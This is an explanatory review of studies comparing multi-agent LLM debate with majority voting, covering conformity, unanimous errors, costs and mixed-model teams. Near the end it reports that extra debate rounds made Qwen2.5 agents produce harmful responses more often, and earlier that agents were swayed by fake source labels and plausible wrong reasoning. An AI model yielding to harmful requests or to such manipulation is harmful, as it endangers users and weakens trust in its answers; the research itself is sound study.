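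Agents were more likely to adopt the majority answer when it was correct. In ten-agent debates on GSM-Hard, agents with a wrong answer adopted a correct majority answer 79% of the time, while agents with a correct answer adopted a wrong majority answer 24% of the time. On MMLU-Hard, the rates were 89% and 60%. This bias towards correct answers could let debate beat a vote, but reflection improved the answers by about as much without it.

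### Teams of three model families

Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran debates among equal numbers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral-8B agents. With 30 agents, the effective number of answers rose from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard and from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA Diamond. Average agreement was 0.82 between agents from the same family and 0.76 between agents from different families.

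The abstract describes mixed-model teams as escaping the hard-ceiling regime, but the fitted value of b was still 0 on all three benchmarks, so mixing the models raised the ceiling without removing it. The formula was also less accurate for these teams, with an average error of 27% when predicting larger teams from smaller ones.

More variety did not guarantee a better vote. The mixed teams scored 44.5% on 200 MMLU-Hard questions, while teams of Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 57.9% on the full set. The comparison is loose because the questions differed, but weaker members can add variety by adding errors.

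### When a changed answer becomes fixed

*Who Convinced Whom?* tests whether agents that lose their independence through debate do so by working through other agents' arguments or by adopting their answers. It uses three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, with three copies of one model in each debate and a reflection control of the same length.

The researchers took responses in which an agent had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question, removed the agent's written reasoning, and made the model answer immediately after reading that round's messages. For Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer matched the agent's new answer in 65.4% of the changes made during debate and 22.3% of those made during reflection. This means that in most of the debate changes, the new answer was already determined before the agent wrote any reasoning.

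| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers already fixed, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Changed answers already fixed, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Accuracy after debate, compared with a vote over first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous errors after debate, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

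Two controls on Qwen3.5-9B support this interpretation. Adding neutral filler before the forced answer made almost no difference. Adding reasoning about an unrelated question reduced the gap between debate and reflection from 43.0 points to 4.6, so reasoning-like text alone does not produce the effect.

An agent that answers early may not have copied its answer, because a model can process the other agents' arguments while reading them. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested the two parts of a message separately and found that the reasoning had more influence than the answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the peers' final answers multiplied the odds of choosing a peer's answer over the agent's own by about 1.8, while seeing only their reasoning multiplied the odds by about 3.7.

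Agents also responded to a message's apparent source as well as its argument, although the source has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Labelling a peer's response as the agent's own earlier response, without changing a word, multiplied the odds in favour of that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Describing the peer as having a strong track record had a larger effect than describing it as a professor.

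### Unanimous errors and the meaning of agreement

Debate in these experiments barely improved on a vote among the agents' first answers, and the gain for Llama 3.1 8B was within the margin of error. But with all three models, the agents more often agreed unanimously on a wrong answer after debate.

The study also followed debates for twelve rounds on a subset of 600 questions. It reports the effective number of voters for questions on which the three agents initially disagreed, so that easy questions don't dominate the result. After twelve rounds of debate, the three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating teams were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting teams. In the main three-round debates, teams that initially split two to one and then became unanimous settled on the initial majority's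 answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

Unanimous errors can become more common without any rise in total errors, because if agents agree more often and accuracy stays the same, more of the wrong answers will be unanimous. Suppose three independent agents answer two-option questions, each with 70% accuracy. They all agree on 37% of the questions, and the shared answer is correct on 93% of those. If the dissenting agent always adopts the majority answer, the team becomes unanimous on every question. The team's accuracy is still 78.4%, the same as majority voting gave before, but a unanimous answer is now correct only 78.4% of the time.

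So even when debate does not harm the final answer, it can remove the information in how the votes were split. A user could treat a two-to-one vote among independent agents as a reason to check the answer or collect more votes. A debate that removes nearly all disagreement also removes this warning, and the size of the lead no longer has the same relation to the chance of being correct as it does with independent votes.

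### A model that agrees less after debate

The largest reported loss from debate comes from *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) and has a different pattern. The study compared debate with reflection and a similar placebo, using teams of ten agents that revised twice. It appeared in May 2026, a month before the work on effective team size. The two studies share both authors and much of their design, so neither independently confirms the other.

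| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Debate | Reflection | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

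Reflection scored higher than debate in all six cases, usually by a few points. The exception was Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, which scored 20.7% after debate and 48.3% after reflection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was within the margin of error on both benchmarks. These figures come from three runs on 100 problems.

Conformity does not explain this collapse. The share of Ministral agents giving the most common answer was lower after debate (42.3%) than after reflection (55.2%), and agents that held a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time. Across the three runs, reflection succeeded and debate failed in 100 cases, and in 56 of these most agents had been correct before the debate. The placebo also did much worse than reflection, which suggests that this model had trouble with the longer prompts whatever they contained.

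Cut-off answers may have contributed. On MMLU-Hard, a limit of 350 tokens per response made 82.2% of Ministral's final debate answers unreadable. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap between reflection and debate from 26.3 points to 3.3. Bertalanič and Fortuna kept the 350-token limit on GSM-Hard because under 1% of answers there were unreadable. But they report 3,384 output tokens per problem for Ministral's debates. If that figure covers the ten agents' final answers, those answers averaged about 338 tokens each, just below the limit. The parser in their June study takes the last number in a response when it finds no marked answer. If the May study used the same rule, it would have counted many unfinished calculations as readable wrong answers.

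The May study also varied how many peers each Qwen2.5-7B agent read. On GSM-Hard, the share of agents giving the most common answer was 73.0% after reflection, 78.4% when agents read two peers and 83.5% when they read nine. On MMLU-Hard, the share was about 82% both after reflection and when agents read two peers, and 90.1% when they read nine. Reading fewer peers therefore preserved some disagreement, but debate was never more accurate than reflection.

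The prompt probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' scores on GSM-Hard. The May prompt asked for the reasoning before the answer, and the June prompt asked for the answer first. Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 25.6% in May and 10.0% in June, and debate scored 58.8% in May and 26.4% in June. Team sizes and response limits also differed, but an agent that must answer before working through the problem is likely to do worse at arithmetic.

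The order may also have exaggerated the difference in variety between debate and reflection. In June, two agents gave the same answer 78% of the time after debate and 42% after reflection. The May figures, which measure agreement differently, are much closer together, at 83.5% and 73.0%. Agents that work out a problem before answering probably agree more even without debate, which leaves less variety for debate to remove.

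### Separating copying from persuasion

An agent that changes its answer after reading others' answers might have changed it anyway. To distinguish these cases, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested five GPT-4o agents on 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which the agents' first answers differed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again from the same first answer under three conditions: with no peer information, with the peers' answers only, and with the peers' answers and reasoning.

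Even without peers, 37.0% of the answers changed. Of the 3,277 that stayed the same without peers, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw only its peers' answers. Another 487 did so only when the agent also saw the peers' reasoning. The changes made without seeing any reasoning most resemble copying, while those that required it most resemble persuasion.

| Type of change | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
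|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peer information | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Adopted a peer's answer without seeing reasoning | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Copying therefore helped somewhat more often than it harmed, while persuasion helped and harmed about equally often. The labels are approximate, because an agent that kept its answer once in the control might not always keep it. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of pairs of identical calls, so some of the changes that look like copying must be due to chance.

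The raw counts also understate how well agents choose among the available answers. Nearly half of the agents that were wrong and stable had no peer with the correct answer. Hao and colleagues compared those that did have such a peer with agents that were correct at first, adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's answer. With reasoning visible, 40.4% of the wrong agents adopted a correct answer and 32.1% of the correct agents adopted a wrong one, so not every convergence is a failure of independence.

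Accuracy still depended heavily on the number of correct peers. In a test where the researchers chose the answers of four peers, accuracy was 5.6% when none was correct, only 14.0% with one correct, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Full debate, in which agents read each other's answers and reasoning, did not improve the final vote beyond reflection. On the disputed questions, the average agent's accuracy was 42.2% after reflection and 45.9% after full debate. But across all 4,900 questions in the sample, the vote scored 77.35% under both conditions, because full debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

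Another experiment measured how much more often models adopt a wrong answer when it comes with a bad argument. The researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, gave each model a correct starting answer and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
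|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that did not solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Plausible wrong reasoning was the most persuasive for all three models. Compared with a bare claim, text that only resembled reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to abandon its answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. The way the cases were selected inflates GPT-4o's figures, so they don't estimate how often it abandons its answer in an ordinary debate.

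Encouraging agents to be more independent did not help either. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and prompted them to judge independently. Among these agents, harmful changes fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A system would have to identify which changes are mistakes to benefit from suppressing conformity.

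### Conformity in large populations

When a question has a correct answer, agents may have good reason to agree, so it is hard to tell conformity from learning. Two studies from 2026 avoided this problem by giving large groups of agents a choice in which no option was better.

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment that Giordano De Marzo and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. Agents then chose again one at a time, after seeing the current choices of all the others. They had no memory of earlier choices, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most of the ten models, from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, tended to pick the more popular option, and a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed.

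The same equation fitted every model, with only one number differing between them. De Marzo and colleagues call this number the majority force, and the equation also describes how atoms in a magnet align. In the simplest version of the magnet model, an agent picks an option with probability

(1 + tanh(f × m)) / 2,

where f is the majority force and m is the option's lead as a share of the group. If the group is split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. With f = 2, the next agent picks the leading option with probability 0.69, so the lead tends to grow. With f below 1, the probability is less than 0.6, and the lead tends to shrink. Random copying would keep it at exactly 0.6, which is the neutral case of the martingale model.

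The majority force was not always strong enough to bring a large group to consensus. Consensus became extremely unlikely above an estimated 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000 agents, the largest size in the experiment. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups. Because the options were meaningless, agents lost nothing by following the majority, so the experiment does not show that they would abandon an answer they had good reason to believe.

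The other study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, *PNAS*), had agents play a naming game. Random pairs of agents each chose a word from a shared list and received a reward if their words matched. Each agent knew only its own recent games, yet whole populations could settle on one word, according to a summary by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen.

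The interactions changed the outcome in three ways. Some populations amplified a preference their agents already had, some reliably favoured one word although their agents were individually neutral, and some settled on the word their agents individually disfavoured. In every combination of model and word pair, larger populations were more predictable, until the winning word was practically certain. This happened at sizes ranging from two agents to about ten thousand, so experiments with small groups could not show what a large group would do.

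As the number of agents grows, the result of a majority vote approaches the answer the model gives most often. A growing population of interacting agents can instead become almost certain to choose an option that its members would usually reject if asked separately.

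## Accuracy and cost as debating agents and rounds are added

As agents join a debate, the amount they read grows much faster than the amount they write. If N agents give first answers and then debate for R rounds, with each answer L tokens long, they write N × (R + 1) × L tokens and read N × (N − 1) × R × L tokens of their peers' answers.

If each answer is 500 tokens long and agents debate for two rounds after their initial answers, five agents write 7,500 tokens and read 20,000. Twenty agents write 30,000 tokens, four times as many, and read 380,000, 19 times as many. In a majority vote without debate, five agents write 2,500 tokens and twenty write 10,000.

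Adding exchanges takes fewer tokens than adding agents if agents read only the latest answers. Five agents read 40,000 tokens over four exchanges, while ten agents read 90,000 over two. Some protocols keep the whole transcript in view, so agents reread each answer in every later exchange, and five agents read 100,000 tokens over four exchanges.

### What counts as the same cost

A model reads all the tokens of a prompt together but writes one token at a time, fetching its parameters from memory again for each. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* uses this difference to estimate running time. For Llama 3.1 70B on eight graphics processors handling 16 requests at once, its formulas give about 0.014 milliseconds per token read and 0.18 per token written, so writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one.

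The table shows how many plain votes would use as much compute as a debate with two exchanges. The comparison leaves out the question and each agent's own earlier answers.

| Debating team | Same number of answers | Same running time | Same total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 15 votes | 18 votes | 55 votes |
| 20 agents | 60 votes | 121 votes | 820 votes |

A comparison at "equal compute" can therefore use either 60 or 820 voting samples against the same debate, depending on how compute is measured. The choice of measure matters most for small teams, because voting usually achieves most of its accuracy gain by 60 samples.

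### Reading fewer answers

In a sparse debate, each of N agents reads the answers of only k peers in each exchange. Over R exchanges, with answers of L tokens, the agents read N × k × R × L tokens in total, which grows in proportion to N when the other values are fixed. With 500-token answers and two exchanges, twenty agents read 40,000 tokens if each reads two peers, compared with 380,000 if each reads all 19 others.

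In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed answers that seemed poor. In one version, the model labels each answer from the previous round as right, wrong or uncertain, and the agents no longer see the rejected ones. In the other, they see only the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. Low perplexity suggests that the model was confident in the answer.

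The extra work of labelling the answers usually raised token use by around 30%, and in one case by 66%. The version that keeps only one answer cut token use by about 30%. The effect on accuracy varied. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, the perplexity rule raised debate's accuracy on MATH by 9.0 points to 80.2%. With the general Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 91.8% to 89.0%.

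Debate with masking still used more tokens than voting. Three agents answering twice produce six answers, and a vote over six independent answers used about half as many tokens as debate without masking in most tests. On MATH, the vote also scored higher than debate with either form of masking, reaching 82.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 44.4% with DeepSeek-Math-7B. Even with the perplexity rule, debates between agents using these models on MATH took over 40% more tokens than the vote.

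### Accuracy with more agents and more rounds

Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate became more accurate with more agents and more rounds. Later studies support the finding about agents better than the one about rounds.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, varied the number of agents and the number of rounds separately on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. Their agents played different experts, spoke in turn and then voted. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, used a similar procedure to decide whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code support a given statement. The table compares the results of both studies with those of three others, counting rounds as each study does.

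| Study | Model and questions | More agents | More rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaesberg and colleagues | Llama 3, StrategyQA | 1 to 10: slight rise | 1 to 10: slight fall, then a jump at ten |
| *M3MAD-Bench* | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 2 to 6: rise of about 3 points | flat or slightly down |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, civil law | 2 to 5: slight rise | 1 to 5: fall |
| *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* | Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | rise up to 4, then fall | flat, or down with two agents |
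| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and MMLU-Pro | 3 to 10: rise | 2 to 10: mostly a rise |
| Tian and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math-7B, same benchmarks | 3 to 10: mixed | 2 to 10: mixed, with some falls |

No single curve here is strong evidence, but the agreement between studies is more convincing. In *M3MAD-Bench*, accuracy on MATH was 53.4%, 55.8%, 53.4%, 57.0% and 56.6% with two, three, four, five and six agents. Each score covers 500 questions and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the rise could be due to chance. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 66.4% and 67.8% with two to five agents and 70.2% with six.

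Part of the gain from extra agents probably comes from the final vote, since a larger team also casts more votes. In the same benchmark, a plain vote over five samples from Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.8% on MATH, while the best debate, with five agents, scored 57.0%.

Extra rounds give agents more chances to abandon correct answers. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, three agents correctly agreed that someone who holds real estate as security must pay its management costs unless the contract says otherwise. In the second round, one agent objected that the article did not mention such an exception. The others accepted the objection, and the team switched to a wrong answer.

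Kaesberg and colleagues tested an additional round by asking agents whether they wanted to replace the final answer. The agents challenged deliberately wrong answers 75% of the time, so they could recognize some errors. But when they challenged the debate's own answers, the replacements had no clear effect on the knowledge benchmarks and made about 3% of the answers worse on StrategyQA and a reading test.

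*M3MAD-Bench* also examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, and more rounds offer little help when the agents share a mistake from the start. In another 17, a correct answer appeared but the final selection missed it.

The main exception is Qwen2.5-7B, which Tian and colleagues found generally gained from extra rounds. On GSM8K, they measured 64.8% accuracy for a single copy, 83.6% for a six-answer vote and 91.8% for debate. Choi and colleagues measured 87.1% for a single copy of the same model and found that voting beat debate. The weaker first answers in Tian and colleagues' set-up may explain why extra rounds helped. If many were unfinished or badly formatted, the agents could fix them by answering again, which a vote does not allow.

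### A model of harm from wrong answers

Tian and colleagues also propose a mathematical model of how wrong answers spread. An agent that reads e wrong answers responds correctly with probability exp(−α × e), however many correct answers it reads alongside them. The constant α measures how easily wrong answers mislead it. If each first answer is correct with probability p, an agent's expected accuracy after one exchange is

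(p + (1 − p) × exp(−α))ᴺ.

With p = 0.7 and α = 0.2, this is 84.6% for three agents, 57.2% for ten and 32.7% for twenty. The model therefore predicts that large debates fail, because adding agents increases the number of wrong answers even though their share stays the same.

This assumption is hard to accept because it implies that six wrong answers are as harmful among fourteen correct ones as they are on their own, and it conflicts with the rising curve for Qwen2.5-7B. Tian and colleagues also conclude that debate can be no more accurate than voting, but their proof compares only bounds on the two accuracies. In the three-agent example, the model gives a correct majority 90.2% of the time after debate and 78.4% before it.

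### Debate and voting with the same budget

Smit and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining answers, but they focused on medical questions. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They tested five debate methods, including the one from Du and colleagues, on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, with about six model calls per question.

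None of the five debate methods significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, majority voting scored higher than Du and colleagues' debate method on six of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible. The largest gap was on MMLU, where voting scored 82.1% and debate 74.7%. Debate led only on MATH, by 75.4% to 74.0%.

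Zhang and colleagues then increased the number of agents from three to nine, or the number of rounds from two to four, and the results changed little in most cases. One debate method kept improving on GSM8K as it went up to nine agents, but it was still less accurate than voting with a similar number of tokens.

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, capped the total number of answers at 16 and split them among two agents answering eight times each, four agents answering four times, or eight agents answering twice. In the limiting case, 16 agents answer once each and a vote decides among their independent answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

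| Model | 2 agents, 8 answers each | 4 agents, 4 each | 8 agents, 2 each | Vote over 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 52.9% | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69.2% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.2% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.8% |

Accuracy rose at almost every step from a few agents debating for many rounds to many agents answering independently. Only GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with eight debating agents than with a vote. Some debates used fewer than 16 answers because they stopped once all agents agreed, but the debating agents also had to read one another's work. On these problems, using the budget for more first answers worked better than using it to revise existing ones.

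### A lead of 13 questions in 1,000

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* reports the opposite order, with debate scoring higher than voting. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, where a single answer scored 64.3%. Voting levelled off at 68.7% with ten samples. Debate peaked at 70.0% with four agents and two rounds, counting the first answers as a round. Mixture-of-agents, in which each layer of models combines the previous layer's answers, reached 71.4% at the largest compute budget and was still improving.

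Debate leads here whether we compare the methods by running time or by total tokens. By the earlier formula, with answers of equal length, four agents and one exchange take as much running time as about nine votes, or as many total tokens as 20 votes. Voting did no better with 20 samples than with ten.

However, chance could explain the 1.3-point lead. Each score has a 95% margin of error of nearly three points. If the two methods had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, which is larger than the lead.

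Because both methods answered the same questions, a more sensitive test uses only the questions that exactly one method answered correctly. Debate was correct on 13 more of these than the other method. If there were D such questions and each was equally likely to favour either method, the difference would have a standard deviation of √D. A lead of 13 is significant at the 5% level only if D is at most 44. If D were about 100, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time.

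Comparing only the best result from each method adds to the uncertainty and favors debate, because the plotted results include twelve debate set-ups but only three sizes of vote above a single answer. If all fifteen were equally accurate and their scores varied independently, the best debate would still beat the best vote by about 1.1 points on average. Testing every set-up on the same questions reduces this effect but does not remove it.

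The evidence for mixture-of-agents is stronger, because it leads voting by 27 questions, which is significant if D is at most 189. The paper also found similar patterns on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and with Llama 3.1 8B. The MMLU-Pro result is reasonable evidence that debate can match voting at this budget, but weak evidence that debate is better.

### Prompts and the order of answers

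Prompts can affect accuracy more than the choice between voting and debate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, voting used step-by-step answers, but Du and colleagues' debate method did not ask for them. On MMLU, telling GPT-4o-mini to think step by step raised the accuracy of a single answer from 65.3% to 80.7%. Debate without this instruction scored 74.7%, well above the fair baseline of 65.3% but below the single answer with the instruction.

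Adding the instruction improved both debate methods that had lacked it, so a difference in prompts explains part of debate's reported loss. It cannot explain all of it, because the other three methods already included instructions for similar reasoning and still lost to majority voting in 20 of 21 comparisons with GPT-4o-mini.

The order in which agents read their peers' answers also affects accuracy. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the answer key to put correct answers last in the prompt. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 22.8 points on two reasoning tasks, and that of GPT-4o-mini by 3 to 4 points. Putting the most common answer last, which doesn't require an answer key, raised accuracy on a logic task by 8.8 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 3.6 with Qwen2.5-7B. Two implementations of the same debate could therefore give different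 results only because they list the answers in a different order.

### How the debate ends

A debate can end with a vote or continue until enough agents agree. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four voting methods with three levels of required agreement, using three Llama 3 8B agents. In their study, voting means that the agents choose among the proposed solutions after a discussion, unlike a count of independent first answers.

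| Benchmark | One step-by-step answer | Debate ending in a ballot | Debate ending in consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and MuSR consists of long murder mysteries. The SQuAD score measures overlap with the correct text, and the other scores measure accuracy. The ballot column leaves out approval voting, in which agents may support any number of solutions. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents tended to approve everything.

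Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge questions and voting works better for reasoning, but nearly all of voting's average lead on reasoning comes from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSR. The two rules were level on StrategyQA, and consensus was better on the SQuAD questions that had no answer in the text. Debates averaged 1.42 rounds with consensus and 3.38 with voting.

Independent first answers made a clearer difference on StrategyQA. In the ordinary procedure, one agent wrote a draft and the others tended to polish it. Requiring every agent to write its own draft raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. A stricter version, in which agents saw one another's solutions from the previous turn but had no other discussion, raised it by 7.4 points.

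Nguyen and colleagues found that the best final rule depended on the model. The table averages accuracy over three years of legal questions.

| Model | Vote over 3 samples, no debate | Debate ending in a ballot | Debate ending in consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

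The two larger models did better with consensus, and the two smaller ones with ballots. These differences are uncertain because the three sets contain only 73 to 109 questions each. The plain vote was also a weak baseline because it used only three samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.1. Samples drawn at that temperature are nearly identical, so voting can't improve much on a single answer. Voting over more varied samples, and more of them, might have closed some of the gap for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

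### Weak models and hard questions

Debate is more likely to beat voting when correct answers are rare but agents can recognize them. Yang and colleagues found some evidence for this on 60 problems from AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for high-school students. With 16 answers per problem, the best debate result was 4.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 2.2% for voting, and 11.1% for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 8.9%. Voting did slightly better with the 14B model and led by 3.4 points with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

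The samples are very small, even though the Qwen scores are averages of three runs. One AIME problem is worth 1.7 points, so each small model gained the equivalent of between one and two problems. The paper's text describes debate as doubling the 3B model's score, but the reported figures show a doubling only for the 1.5B model.

The stronger evidence is that debate often led a team to adopt a correct minority answer. When four Qwen2.5-3B agents debated MATH-500 problems and only one was correct at first, the team reached the right answer 64% of the time. In Hao and colleagues' experiment on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o was much worse at adopting a lone correct peer's answer. Mathematical working is easier to check than a recalled fact, which may explain some of the difference.

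Debate does not always help a weak model. Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy on legal questions, and Nguyen and colleagues found that its agents tended to accept a flawed reading of the law and repeat it. Qwen3-8B is a similar size but gained from debate on the same questions, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether debate will help.

Choosing a stronger model can matter more than choosing a protocol. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Llama 3.1 8B scored below 53% on MMLU-Pro with every combination of voting, debate and other methods tested. The 70B model scored 64.3% with a single answer per question, and its estimated running time was shorter than that of the largest 8B set-ups.

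Yang and colleagues also tested harmful requests, which a model should refuse. Extra rounds of debate among Qwen2.5-3B agents made harmful responses more common, though the increase was smaller than when one agent repeatedly revised its own response. Of the Qwen2.5 sizes tested, only the 14B model gave harmful responses less often after debate than when it answered once.

Most of these comparisons used models that do not reason at length before answering, but Tian and colleagues also tested one that does, QwQ-32B. On the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a single answer and a vote over six answers both scored 80.0%, and debate scored 76.7%, which is one fewer problem solved. On MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, debate was within 0.2 points of a single answer. On AIME 2025, a single answer scored only 56.7%, and the two masked forms of debate scored 73.3% and 76.7%.

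## Teams made of different models

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, more votes from that model cannot correct the result, but votes from a different model sometimes can. If each model contributes the same number of samples, a mixed team's vote approaches the most common answer across all the models as the number of samples grows. The gain from mixing models depends on whether they fail on different questions and how close they are in accuracy.

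### Failures on different questions

Suppose three models are tested on ten questions, and each model's most common answer is correct on seven of them, so a vote among many agents running any one model scores 70%. Suppose instead that each model casts one vote for its most common answer, and assume that models that fail on the same question give the same wrong answer.

| How the failures fall | Model A fails on | Model B fails on | Model C fails on | Vote of the three |
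|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Mostly together | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Always together | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 7 of 10 |
| Mostly in pairs | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 6 of 10 |

In the last row, the team does worse than any of its members, because two wrong models outvote a correct one on four questions.

A majority vote over samples pooled from three models can be correct even when each model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose the models give the correct answer with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and each otherwise gives a single wrong answer that the other two never give. The correct answer then makes up 37% of the pool, and the most common wrong answer only 23%. If all three models gave the same wrong answer, it would make up 63% of the pool and win.

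The correlation between pairs of models' errors is not enough to predict the accuracy of a majority vote, as is also true of samples from one model. Suppose three models each answer half of a set of two-option questions correctly, and no pair's errors are correlated. If exactly one model is wrong on three quarters of the questions and all three are wrong on the rest, the vote is 75% accurate. If exactly two are wrong on three quarters of the questions and none is wrong on the rest, it is 25% accurate.

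Any method that returns one member's answer will fail on a problem that every member gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%.

### How far models' errors coincide

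*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of models on two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. This measure excludes questions that both models answer correctly, since they necessarily agree on those.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | If models chose wrong options at random |
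|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Part of the excess arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two independent models choose among three wrong options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they agree 46% of the time. The cause of the agreement doesn't matter to a vote, since a tempting wrong option collects votes either way.

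More accurate models shared more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Being from the same company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, which hosts many variants of the same open models, being from the same company adds 7 points, having the same architecture adds 8, and the same rise in accuracy adds 5.

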